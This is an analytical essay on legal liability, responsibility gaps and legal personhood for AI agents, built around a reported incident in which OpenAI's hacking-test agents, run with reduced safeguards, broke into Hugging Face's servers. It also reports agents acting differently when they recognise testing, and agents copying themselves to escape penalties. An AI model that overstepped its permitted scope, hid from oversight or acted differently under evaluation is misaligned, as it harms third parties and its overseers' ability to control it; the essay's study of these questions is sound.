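Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American politician who sues a newspaper over a false story has to show that the paper knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule protects journalists, who might otherwise be too frightened to criticise politicians. A chatbot that invents a bribery conviction knows nothing in the relevant sense, so the politician would lose. Yet software has no freedom of speech to protect and can't be frightened into silence. Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether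 the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such inventions.

Under their approach, a court considering the Hugging Face case would ask what a careful company would have done before running the hacking test. It would not need to decide whether the agent that objected to the attack meant what it wrote. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2026) also suggests that negligence may fit the case better than the CFAA, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety measures in an environment that turned out not to contain the agents.

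The proposal hardly depends on the second premise, which is open to objection because, on functional accounts of agency, these systems may well have something like intentions. If the agents did have intentions, that would be a reason to treat their acts like those of employees, and the company would be liable on that ground too.

A more serious limitation is that objective standards suit lawsuits over money, where Ayres and Balkin mostly apply them, but are harder to defend when the penalty is prison. The mental element excuses people, and it also protects them by stopping the state from imprisoning someone for an accident. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent committed an unlawful act.

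It's also unclear what reasonable care requires when the technology is only months old. Before July, few people would have thought to check whether test agents had built a message board, but a developer that doesn't check now has a much weaker excuse. The standard adapts to experience, which is an advantage over a fixed rule, though it may adapt too late to help the first victim.

Some victims and officials have already brought civil claims. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes two suits against OpenAI. One, by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, relies partly on California's hacking statute, so it may face the same difficulty over intention. The other, by Florida's attorney general, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright expects the state to rely on consumer protection law, where intention is less of a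 problem.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A bill now before Congress would extend criminal law to careless developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, described the idea at a hearing on 30 September. He said that an AI agent is a product, and that its makers should be responsible if they made it recklessly and it shut down a hospital emergency room or a bank. Ohm, who testified at the same hearing, agreed that having to prove intent could limit the hacking laws, and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

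Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. It has separate rules for those who run AI agents and those who build them.

Provisions of the CFAA would apply to an *agent operator* who knowingly runs an AI agent that, in MeriTalk's words, "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Read literally, "recklessly" describes the software, so a court would have to decide whether a program had consciously ignored a risk. Ayres and Balkin want to avoid that kind of inquiry. Hawley's own account makes more sense because it describes the user's conduct. In an opinion piece quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

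An *agent developer* would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking. "Had reason to know" is an objective standard, close to negligence. The bill would also let the federal attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Murphy says the heads of AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

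In the July incident, OpenAI was both operator and developer. A prosecutor could easily show that the company knew what its agents could do, because the test was meant to measure their hacking skills. The trial would be about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and the company's timeline would be important evidence. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers.

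The bill thus closes the gap in the CFAA, but much depends on what "reasonable" means. Any capable model can write software, so it can probably also help someone break into software. Most developers therefore have reason to know that their models have some hacking ability, and only the safeguards separate a lawful release from a crime. This is a problem for people who publish models for anyone to copy, because a stranger can remove the safeguards, and it may be hard to say which of several people who altered the model should have prevented the harm.

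The bill hasn't become law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. The bill's prospects look uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing talked about staying ahead of China.

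### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has already passed a narrower law. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to civil cases in which someone claims that AI harmed them. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law bars defendants from "arguing that the AI itself caused the harm" (PYMNTS, 2026), but it leaves other defences alone. A company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that another party was partly at fault. So a company does not automatically pay whenever its AI hurts someone, although people sometimes describe the law as broader than it is.

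Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments, and the agent cancels a patient's cancer scan. Under AB 316, the clinic can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can argue that it tested the agent on ten thousand bookings, that a nurse checked every cancellation, and that the agent canceled the scan because a hospital computer sent the wrong code. The patient still has to prove everything her claim requires, including intention if the claim depends on it.

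The law therefore rules out one bad argument but leaves open who is responsible, which seems sensible. Without this law, a company might gain by giving its agents more freedom and keeping less track of them.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Legislatures can make someone pay, but it's a different question whether anyone deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, argued in 2004 that learning machines cause harms for which nobody is responsible. He called this the *responsibility gap*. One can set out his argument like this:

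1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he had enough control over it. He must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manufacturer determines how the machine behaves, and the operator decides whether to use it as the manual says.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it operates, and follows rules that no person wrote.
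4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, even in principle, predict everything it will do.
5. So neither of them has enough control to be responsible for the harm that this behaviour causes.
6. The machine isn't responsible either.
7. Society won't realistically give up such machines. So it will face harms for which no one is responsible.

The third premise needs some updating because the models behind today's AI agents mostly don't change while they work. But training has already given them rules that nobody wrote, so the conclusion in the fourth step still holds.

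The fifth step is much weaker. People can usually be responsible for a harm without predicting exactly what it will be. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to the owner of a tiger who left the cage unlocked. The owner doesn't know whether the tiger will bite anyone, or whom, but he knows that it could. OpenAI could have predicted that agents trained and told to break into software might break into the wrong software, even though it couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

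Matthias could answer that the tiger's owner knows what kind of harm to expect, whereas an AI agent may cause a kind that nobody has thought of. If so, there are gaps in responsibility, but they are smaller than he suggests, and each closes once people have seen that kind of harm. The attack on Hugging Face isn't a good example of such a gap.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) presents a more convincing case. AI agents can now hire people through online job platforms. In Krook's scenario, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent decides to reach it by committing a crime. It pays people to carry out separate parts, such as collecting a package and leaving it at an address. Criminal law usually deals with such helpers through the doctrine of the *innocent agent*, which lets the helper go free and convicts whoever used them, but here that would be a piece of software. The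 user wanted nothing illegal, the helpers did not know they were part of a crime, and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution.

Krook proposes to make users and hired helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and to punish those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. The second proposal seems fair. Strict criminal liability for helpers is harder to accept, because it would close the responsibility gap by punishing the person with the least control, and could convict a courier who had no idea what was in the package.

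### Many hands and moral crumple zones

Two other problems look like a responsibility gap but have different causes and cures.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, wrote in 1996 about the problem of *many hands*, a phrase she took from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all contributed to the accidents. When so many people contribute a little, each can blame the others, and outsiders find it hard to say who did what.

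In the problem of many hands, plenty of people may be at fault and a better investigation would find them, whereas in Matthias's responsibility gap nobody is at fault even when all the facts are known. OpenAI's failures in May and July look far more like a case of many hands, because several people each knew about or neglected a different part of the problem.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the Downstream Principle, a general rule for tracing responsibility through chains of requests and advice. He argues that whoever receives a request or advice is free to refuse it, so responsibility lies with the receiver, not the sender. On this view, a language model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, the software that acts on the response is responsible for acting, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility.

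Burgess's argument usefully corrects the idea that whoever gives an order controls what follows, but it works badly when the receiver knows less than the sender. A small shop that rents an AI agent is free not to use it but, unlike the developer, can't inspect the model. Burgess adds that a provider's negligence could shift the balance of blame. If so, deciding who is responsible depends mostly on ordinary ideas about care and knowledge.

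The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over what happened. She called this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

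She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her the tedious task of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, which people are known to do badly. A moral crumple zone is easy to overlook because somebody has been blamed and the matter seems closed. If OpenAI had dismissed the engineer who repaired the test system in July and done nothing more, there would have been no apparent gap in responsibility, but most of the explanation would have been missing.

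### Are there four gaps, or none?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the word "responsibility" covers four things, and that AI can create a gap in each of them separately.

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed or punished for a harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't understand or explain their own part in what happened, as when a doctor follows an AI system's advice and can't tell the patient why.
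- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation from officials, for example because nobody at a welfare office knows why its software stopped someone's payments.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build or use a system aren't aware enough, able enough or motivated enough to prevent harm.

Listing these gaps separately is more useful than treating them as one, because a remedy for one can leave the others open. Strict liability may compensate Hugging Face without giving anyone an explanation. METR's investigation explained much of what happened but punished nobody. The failure to notice the message board in time belongs to the last gap on the list, and blaming someone later does not repair it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also stress that the gaps have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones. They propose designing both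 machines and institutions so that people keep meaningful control.

The philosopher Peter Königs is sceptical about responsibility gaps. In a 2022 article, he challenges those who worry about them to say more clearly when such gaps occur and why they would be bad.

The first challenge is difficult because we hold people responsible for risks they knowingly take. Someone who fires a gun into the air in a crowded city can't predict where the bullet will land, but if it hits a child, nobody says there is a responsibility gap. A company that releases an agent whose behaviour it can't predict seems to be taking a risk too. If the risk was reasonable and the company was careful, a harmful result may just be an accident. Many accidents are already nobody's fault, such as a healthy tree falling on a parked car, and it isn't obvious why accidents caused by software should be a new kind of problem.

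The second challenge concerns why a gap would be bad. One common worry is that companies will be careless if nobody is to blame. But the law can make them pay damages without blaming them, and an autonomous system might also be safer than the people it replaces. Another worry comes from the ethics of war, where some philosophers think a killing is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. Königs thinks neither worry justifies the alarm. Lawyers have reached a related conclusion about civil claims. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper arguing that autonomy by itself shouldn't create a responsibility gap.

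The legal philosopher John Danaher gave one reason to care in 2016. He argued that people strongly want to see someone punished for serious harm. When a robot causes the harm and no one deserves punishment, that desire remains, which he called a *retribution gap*. People may then punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. A falling tree doesn't provoke the same reaction because, unlike some AI systems, it doesn't write out a plan before causing harm. Königs could reply that this is a reason to change people's expectations, and that wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves it.

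A better reply, based on the four-part list, is that victims want more than money and punishment. They also want someone to explain what happened, recognise that it was wrong, and make sure it doesn't happen again. Insurance provides none of this, and a company that can't explain its own system may be unable to provide it either.

One accident is also different from a policy of accepting many. A company that runs ten million copies of an agent can be nearly certain that some will cause harm, even though each harm looks like bad luck. Treating these harms as separate accidents would hide someone's decision to accept them. This partly supports Königs, because it shows that someone is often responsible. But it also explains why people talk of a gap, since nobody appears to have done anything wrong in any single case.

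Königs seems right that a pure culpability gap is rare, and that AI systems don't create one merely by being unpredictable. The harder problems are explanation and prevention, which exist even when victims can sue a rich company.

### How people assign causes and blame

Philosophers who write about gaps often rely on what "we" would say about a case. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments that asked British and American participants recruited online, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Everyone read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the outcome, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

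In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack bank accounts. The second experiment varied how much the human had decided. The user ordered the hacking, asked only for money, or asked for neither, in which case the system itself decided to seek power and needed money to do so. In the third experiment, an AI system gave the instructions and a human did the hacking.

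The table gives the average ratings for the human and the AI. The effect size, *d*, is the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varied across participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Who decided what | Cause: human / AI | *d* | Blame: human / AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack (first experiment) | 42 / 80 | 0.78 | 45 / 78 | 0.66 |
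| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 / 62 | 0.52 | 87 / 47 | 0.96 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack (second experiment) | 51 / 80 | 0.69 | 50 / 74 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 / 78 | 0.58 | 49 / 73 | 0.44 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 83 / 57 | 0.67 | 87 / 57 | 0.73 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 92 / about 26 | about 1.8 | 94 / 25 | 1.80 |

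(The paper prints an effect size of 0.28 for causation in the last case, but its other statistics imply about 1.8.)

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the hacking. But when a human and an AI system were both involved, one ordering the crime and the other carrying it out, the human got more of the blame in either role, perhaps because participants thought that a person can refuse an order and a program can't. The AI's ratings hardly changed when it chose the goal as well as the means, so participants seem to have cared much less about who wanted the money than about who decided on the hacking.

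The fourth experiment added a developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or never run such a test. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. When the user had asked only for money, they rated the developer about as highly as the AI, although the AI had done the hacking. Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI mostly unchanged.

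In the last experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the hacking, the tool got somewhat more blame than the model (79 against 70). More surprisingly, compared with the second experiment, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and their blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had asked for exactly the same thing in both.

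These experiments count against one version of the responsibility gap. People still look for a responsible human when an AI system acts by itself, at least if someone tells them what its developer did wrong. The experiments also matter for the courts, because American juries will probably decide some of these cases and, as Carro and Lagnado point out, judgments about legal causes often rest on common sense. A company's lawyers might therefore gain by describing an agent as a chain of components, or by emphasizing what it chose to do. AB 316 bars the argument that the AI acted autonomously, but jurors may still think it did.

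This evidence is limited because the participants read about one kind of invented crime, knew for certain what each party had done, and had no victim in front of them and nothing at stake. We also don't know what they meant when they rated an AI system's blame at 78 out of 100. Some may have thought it deserved punishment, while others may have blamed it in roughly the way people blame a faulty brake.

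Even much better experiments couldn't settle who ought to answer for such harm. They measure whom people blame, and people can be wrong about that, as they often have been about accused witches and unlucky generals. In the last experiment, participants halved the responsibility they assigned to the user when the same software was described as two parts, but the description can't have changed how responsible the user was. If ordinary judgements change with the description, we need some other basis for deciding which description a court should use.

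It is better to start with what each party knew, could have done to prevent the harm, and stood to gain from the risk. For the break-in at Hugging Face, all three point mainly to OpenAI. For a shopkeeper who asks a rented agent to find cheaper stock, they point mainly to the developer, unless she ignored a warning. They give no clear answer for the courier with the package, who was paid a few dollars and could have asked what was in it.

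## Legal status: thing, person or something between

A court that knows who ought to pay for a harm still needs a defendant it can summon and property it can take. Western law has mostly used two categories, things and persons. A *thing*, such as a lorry or a dog, can be owned, and its owner, user or maker is responsible for the damage it does. A *person* can own things, make contracts, sue and be sued. Both human beings and companies are persons in this sense. AI agents count as things almost everywhere today.

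Some lawyers and computer scientists think AI agents fit neither legal category, thing or person, and have proposed a status in between. A simple test is to ask whom a victim could sue, what a court could seize, and whether the threat of a lawsuit or seizure would make anyone behave better.

### Agents as products

At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," MeriTalk reports. He objected to companies that call their technology potentially uncontrollable and then avoid paying for the damage. A year earlier, he and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. His office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), compares AI systems to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the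 parents can sue the maker. The bill would allow claims for defective design, among others, and let states keep stronger protections, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* by the law firm Leake & Andersson.

This approach does well on all three questions. The victim sues the developer, which has money for a court to seize and can change how it trains its models. But calling a model a product doesn't by itself make the developer liable, because the maker usually pays only if the product was defective. Copies of a model don't differ from one another the way a toy car with a loose wheel differs from the others that left the factory, so a victim will usually have to show that the design was bad or the warnings inadequate. An agent that pays ten thousand invoices correctly and sends one payment to a fraudster may have a defective design, or it may have made the kind of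 mistake that a good accountant occasionally makes. The fault may also lie in a scaffold that another company built.

Hawley seems to have two standards in mind. At the hearing he spoke of companies that make a product recklessly. But Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, also quotes him as saying that whoever makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm. A careful company would have to pay only under the second standard.

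The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its 1985 directive on product liability left it unclear whether software was a product. The replacement, adopted in October 2024, counts software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to learn after its sale. The maker stays liable for defects caused by updates under its control, and a court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively hard to prove. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

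Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, object that such rules assume a clear chain of control from the manufacturer to the product, and that this control weakens as a system adapts. The provisions on learning and updates answer part of this objection. A larger gap is that only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company, and the traveller who overpaid $30 for a flight couldn't because she lost only money. The directive suits cases like a care robot dropping a patient, but AI agents have so far mostly taken data and wasted money. The model behind most of the July attack was also never on the market.

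### What a legal person is

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki argued in 2019 that legal personhood is a bundle of legal positions, and that an entity can hold some without the rest. Some protect or benefit their holder, such as owning property. Others allow the holder to act, such as by making contracts, or require it to answer for its acts, such as by paying damages. The table simplifies his list and applies it to four cases.

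| Legal position | Adult | Newborn | Company | AI agent today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can own property | yes | yes | yes | no |
| can sue when wronged | yes | through a guardian | yes | no |
| can't be bought or sold | yes | yes | no | no |
| can make contracts of its own | yes | no | yes | no |
| can owe damages | yes | hardly ever | yes | no |
| can commit a crime | yes | no | yes | no |

Lawmakers let companies own property as legal persons so that the companies could outlast their founders and creditors would know what they could claim. Nobody infers from this legal personhood that a company has feelings or deserves a vote. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, relies on this when he separates *moral status*, which concerns what we owe to something, from *legal agency*, which concerns how we organise responsibility. On his account, animals can have moral status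 without legal agency, and the reverse is true of companies.

Kurki's theory improves on asking whether an AI agent "is" a person, because it replaces one unanswerable question with several practical ones. But the legal positions it separates aren't completely independent. An agent that could owe damages but not own property would have no money to pay them. If it could own property but had nobody to represent it in court, it could lose everything to a false claim.

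Companies have people behind them. A fine reduces what the shareholders own, and managers who break the law can lose their jobs or go to prison. So companies show that the law can treat almost anything as a person, but not that penalties would work on a legal person with no people behind it.

### Electronic persons

The best-known proposal for a new status is now mostly of historical interest. In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

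If robots had been made legal persons, a victim could have sued the robot itself and received whatever it owned or its insurance paid. Any deterrent effect would have been on the people who paid the premiums, because they would have wanted cheaper insurance. But insurance can have that effect without making the robot a legal person, as it does for cars. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against robot personhood in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed a law to create it. In 2020 the European Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

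### Chartered Autonomous Entities

More recent proposals rely less on how sophisticated a system is. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that societies decide who is a person rather than discover it, and that they should decide based on the problem that needs solving. They define personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations". The bundle contains what the entity owes others and what others owe it. It is addressable if people can identify the entity, communicate with it and make it face consequences.

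Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it causes harm. They compare the agent to a ship. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, so maritime law lets a victim sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can sell the ship and pay the victim.

For an agent with goals of its own to pursue, they suggest a status called a *Chartered Autonomous Entity*. It would have three rights:

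- perpetuity, so that it can outlast its founder as a company can;
- property;
- contract.

It would also have four duties:

- mandate adherence, or keeping to the purpose in its charter;
- transparency;
- systemic non-harm, or not damaging the wider systems in which it operates;
- self-maintenance.

A *Flexible* Autonomous Entity would have no duty to follow a mandate. A *Temporary* one would have no right to exist indefinitely and would have to delete itself under specified conditions.

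A victim could sue the entity. A court could seize its money or the registration it needs to trade legally, or order what Leibo and colleagues call the "arrest" of its software. They also borrow from Roman law, in which an owner could give a slave a separate fund for business, the *peculium*, and was liable only up to its value. The law could likewise require an AI agent to have a deposit or insurance before it could operate.

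Deterrence is harder because an agent that expects a penalty can copy itself and get new credentials. Leibo and colleagues see two ways to prevent this. Under the first, each agent has a permanent, non-transferable identifier and puts up a deposit that it loses if it misbehaves. Under the second, an agent can operate only within a network of supervisors and peers, who face milder penalties if they fail to watch it. In either case, the companies that run the underlying models would turn away agents without valid credentials. This could work for the strongest commercial models, but an agent running on a model that anyone can download doesn't need those companies' permission.

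The comparison with ships is also weaker than it looks. Seizing a ship puts pressure on its owner, who wants it back, and there is only one ship to seize. With an ownerless agent, a court has nobody to pressure, and other copies may keep running after it seizes one. Seizing the agent's bank balance would still compensate the victim, which is probably the best argument for the proposal.

An alternative is to require every agent to have a human or corporate owner and to switch off any that doesn't. Leibo and colleagues think this would often fail, because owners die or hide behind shell companies. They add that an ownerless agent may be doing useful work, such as settling disputes that people have come to trust it with. But a new owner could take over a useful agent. A right to perpetuity is also an odd remedy for the problem of agents outliving everyone responsible for them.

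Brensing would use ordinary company law. An AI system would run an operating company with a limited purpose, and a holding company under human control would own it and bear ultimate liability. The A-corp also puts an AI system in charge of a company that people own. Brensing writes that a pilot with European limited companies is under development. A victim could sue both companies, and the people in the holding company would want to avoid paying damages. This makes the proposal more practical than creating a new kind of legal person, but it also means that most of the deterrence comes from human liability, as it does under product law.

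### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever runs them and will break the law on request. A corrupt official who wants a journalist's files stolen currently needs human helpers, some of whom may refuse. O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse too, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, and that the law should therefore impose duties on the agents directly. An agent with such duties would be a "legal actor", but it wouldn't need any rights and so wouldn't have to be a full legal person.

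*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes two ways to fit human laws to AI agents. Lawmakers could adapt legal concepts, for instance by asking what a "reasonable robot" would have done. Or developers could train agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. The second way is simpler, but the problem of the mental element remains.

A law-following agent owns nothing that a court could seize, so a victim would gain little from suing it and would still have to sue the developer or deployer. The agent's own duties would give the court a standard for judging whether the developer had trained it properly. Giving an agent legal duties relies on that training rather than on the threat of punishment. This is an advantage if penalties don't work on software, but it means the law affects the agent's behavior only if the training succeeds.

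The evidence is mixed. Kolt reports from unpublished projects at his laboratory that just telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes makes it more compliant. He also notes that agents often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and that a very capable agent might break the law in ways that are hard to detect. The agents at Hugging Face, which ran with reduced safeguards, mostly went ahead with the attack even though they knew the rule.

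An agent can also be wrong about the law. If it refuses to help a tenant withhold rent from a landlord who won't repair the heating, she may lose a legal right. O'Keefe and his colleagues focus on clear and serious duties, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, where such mistakes should be rarer.

### A scheme with three tiers

Ning and Ding would sort robots and AI agents by how deeply they engage with the world in four ways, abbreviated CPST: cyber (computing), physical action, social relationships and thinking. Assessors would rate each as minimal, moderate or deep, and the combination of ratings would determine which rules apply.

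| Tier | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | factory robot arms, recommendation algorithms | strict safety certification; manufacturers pay under product law |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | companion robots, AI tutors | creators and deployers owe duties of care; the system gets limited rights |
| CPST-Integrated Agents | future general AI, systems that run a city | the system becomes a legal person with its own rights and duties |

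In the first two tiers, a victim would mostly sue a company, which has money available to pay damages and can change its behaviour. She could sue the system itself only in the third tier, where the scheme has the same difficulties as the Chartered Autonomous Entity.

The middle tier addresses a harm that product law neglects. An old man may become attached to a care robot within weeks and suffer when the company turns it off. Ning and Ding would protect such robots from arbitrary deactivation because of their role in people's lives rather than any feelings of their own. But if the man is the one who suffers, it seems simpler to give the right to him.

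The scheme gives priority to social relationships, which makes it a poor guide to danger. The agents at Hugging Face computed and planned with great independence, but they had no bodies and almost no relationships with people. They would probably be Confined Actors, a tier for systems with limited impact, while a robot that reads bedtime stories would be in the tier above. Ning and Ding also want a new assessment after major updates or about a year of use, but an agent can change much sooner if someone gives it new tools.

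### Hiding behind an artificial person

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use artificial persons to escape liability. Ning and Ding call this danger "responsibility laundering". Suppose a company builds a risky trading agent, has it declared a person, and puts $10,000 in its account. The agent earns the company large profits and then causes $5 million in losses. The victims can recover at most $10,000 from the agent, and the company keeps its profits.

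Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985. The British courts held that the Council was a legal person in its own right, so its creditors couldn't make the member states pay its debts.

Supporters of personhood reply that the law could require a large deposit or insurance, and that courts already sometimes look behind a company that exists only to cheat its creditors. Deposits help only if someone can estimate the possible damage in advance, which is difficult for a new kind of agent. Leibo and colleagues mainly want personhood for agents whose owners nobody can find. This would not shield known companies from liability, but it could reward owners for becoming hard to find.

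A better reply is to make the artificial person liable in addition to the people behind it. This meets the objection almost completely, but investors could then lose more than they put in, which removes one of the main attractions of creating such a person. If a solvent company is responsible for an agent, it's hard to see what personhood would add. The case for personhood is stronger when an agent has money but no owner.

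### Harm without a broken law

All these proposals assume that an agent will mostly do no harm if it obeys the law or pays when it doesn't. Kolt doubts this. Existing laws were written for people, and he argues that billions of agents making very fast decisions could do great damage even if each decision is harmless and lawful.

Suppose half a million travellers want to fly on the same weekend. Each asks an AI agent for options, and each agent places a free hold on three seats, as airlines allow, while its user decides. The planes then look full, prices jump, and people without agents pay more or stay at home. If each agent were a legal person, these people could sue the agents, but no agent has broken a law or done anything else wrong.

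Kolt admits that the worry isn't entirely new, since governments and corporations have long had powers that no individual has. He calls the law's record in dealing with them "mixed". The more successful rules often address size and total effect. Competition law restricts a dominant firm from doing things that a corner shop may do, and banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. A rule on total seat holds would have to bind the airlines or the companies that supply the agents, because a single agent can't tell how many seats the others are holding. Kolt's argument is therefore a reason to regulate total effects as well as individual acts, but it doesn't favour one legal status over another.

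### States that deny personhood to AI

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance, starting with Idaho in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The statute, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It also preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho recognised as legal persons before July 2022.

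North Dakota followed in 2023 by excluding AI from its general definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. The ban also covers land, plants, atmospheric gases and the weather, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes.

Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the bill excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Companies aren't natural persons either, so that wording alone wouldn't stop Tennessee from giving an AI system a company's status. AI Law Wiki's later *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering legal personhood generally and reports that the governor signed the bill. But in June The Regulatory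 Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and it was still moving through the legislature in April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told the Oklahoma Voice that AI shouldn't have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

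The Regulatory Review criticises these laws as premature and says that they close the question permanently, but a legislature can repeal its own statute. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that lawmakers can't resolve whether an AI system is conscious, which is a scientific and philosophical question. It treats legal personhood as a choice with benefits and drawbacks, and argues that lawmakers should avoid making a lasting decision on it for now.

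The bans may also do less than their sponsors hope. Idaho's law stops an AI system from being a person, but it doesn't mention companies run by AI systems, where the company is the person. It is also unclear whether the law would prevent Idaho from giving AI agents legal duties, as O'Keefe and his colleagues propose. It would if a person is anything that can have rights or duties, but probably not if personhood requires more of Kurki's bundle.

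Ohio's House Bill 469, which a Republican lawmaker introduced in 2025, is more thorough. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that it would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would make human owners or developers responsible for any harm. A company could not formally appoint an AI manager under the bill, but it could still let an agent make every recommendation and have a human director sign them all.

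## Control: what it means to be in charge of many agents

A company director who signs every recommendation an AI agent makes has the final say on paper, but that doesn't settle whether she controls the company. People use the word "control" for at least four things:

- causing an outcome;
- being able to intervene, by stopping or changing what is happening;
- choosing the goal;
- holding the formal right to decide.

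A woman who drives her own car to the shops makes it move, can stop it, chooses where it goes, and has the right to decide whether it runs at all. On a railway, these are divided. The driver makes the train move, a signaller can halt it, a planner chose where it goes, and the rail company has the right to decide whether it runs. A passenger who falls against the emergency brake stops the train, but nobody would say he is in control of it.

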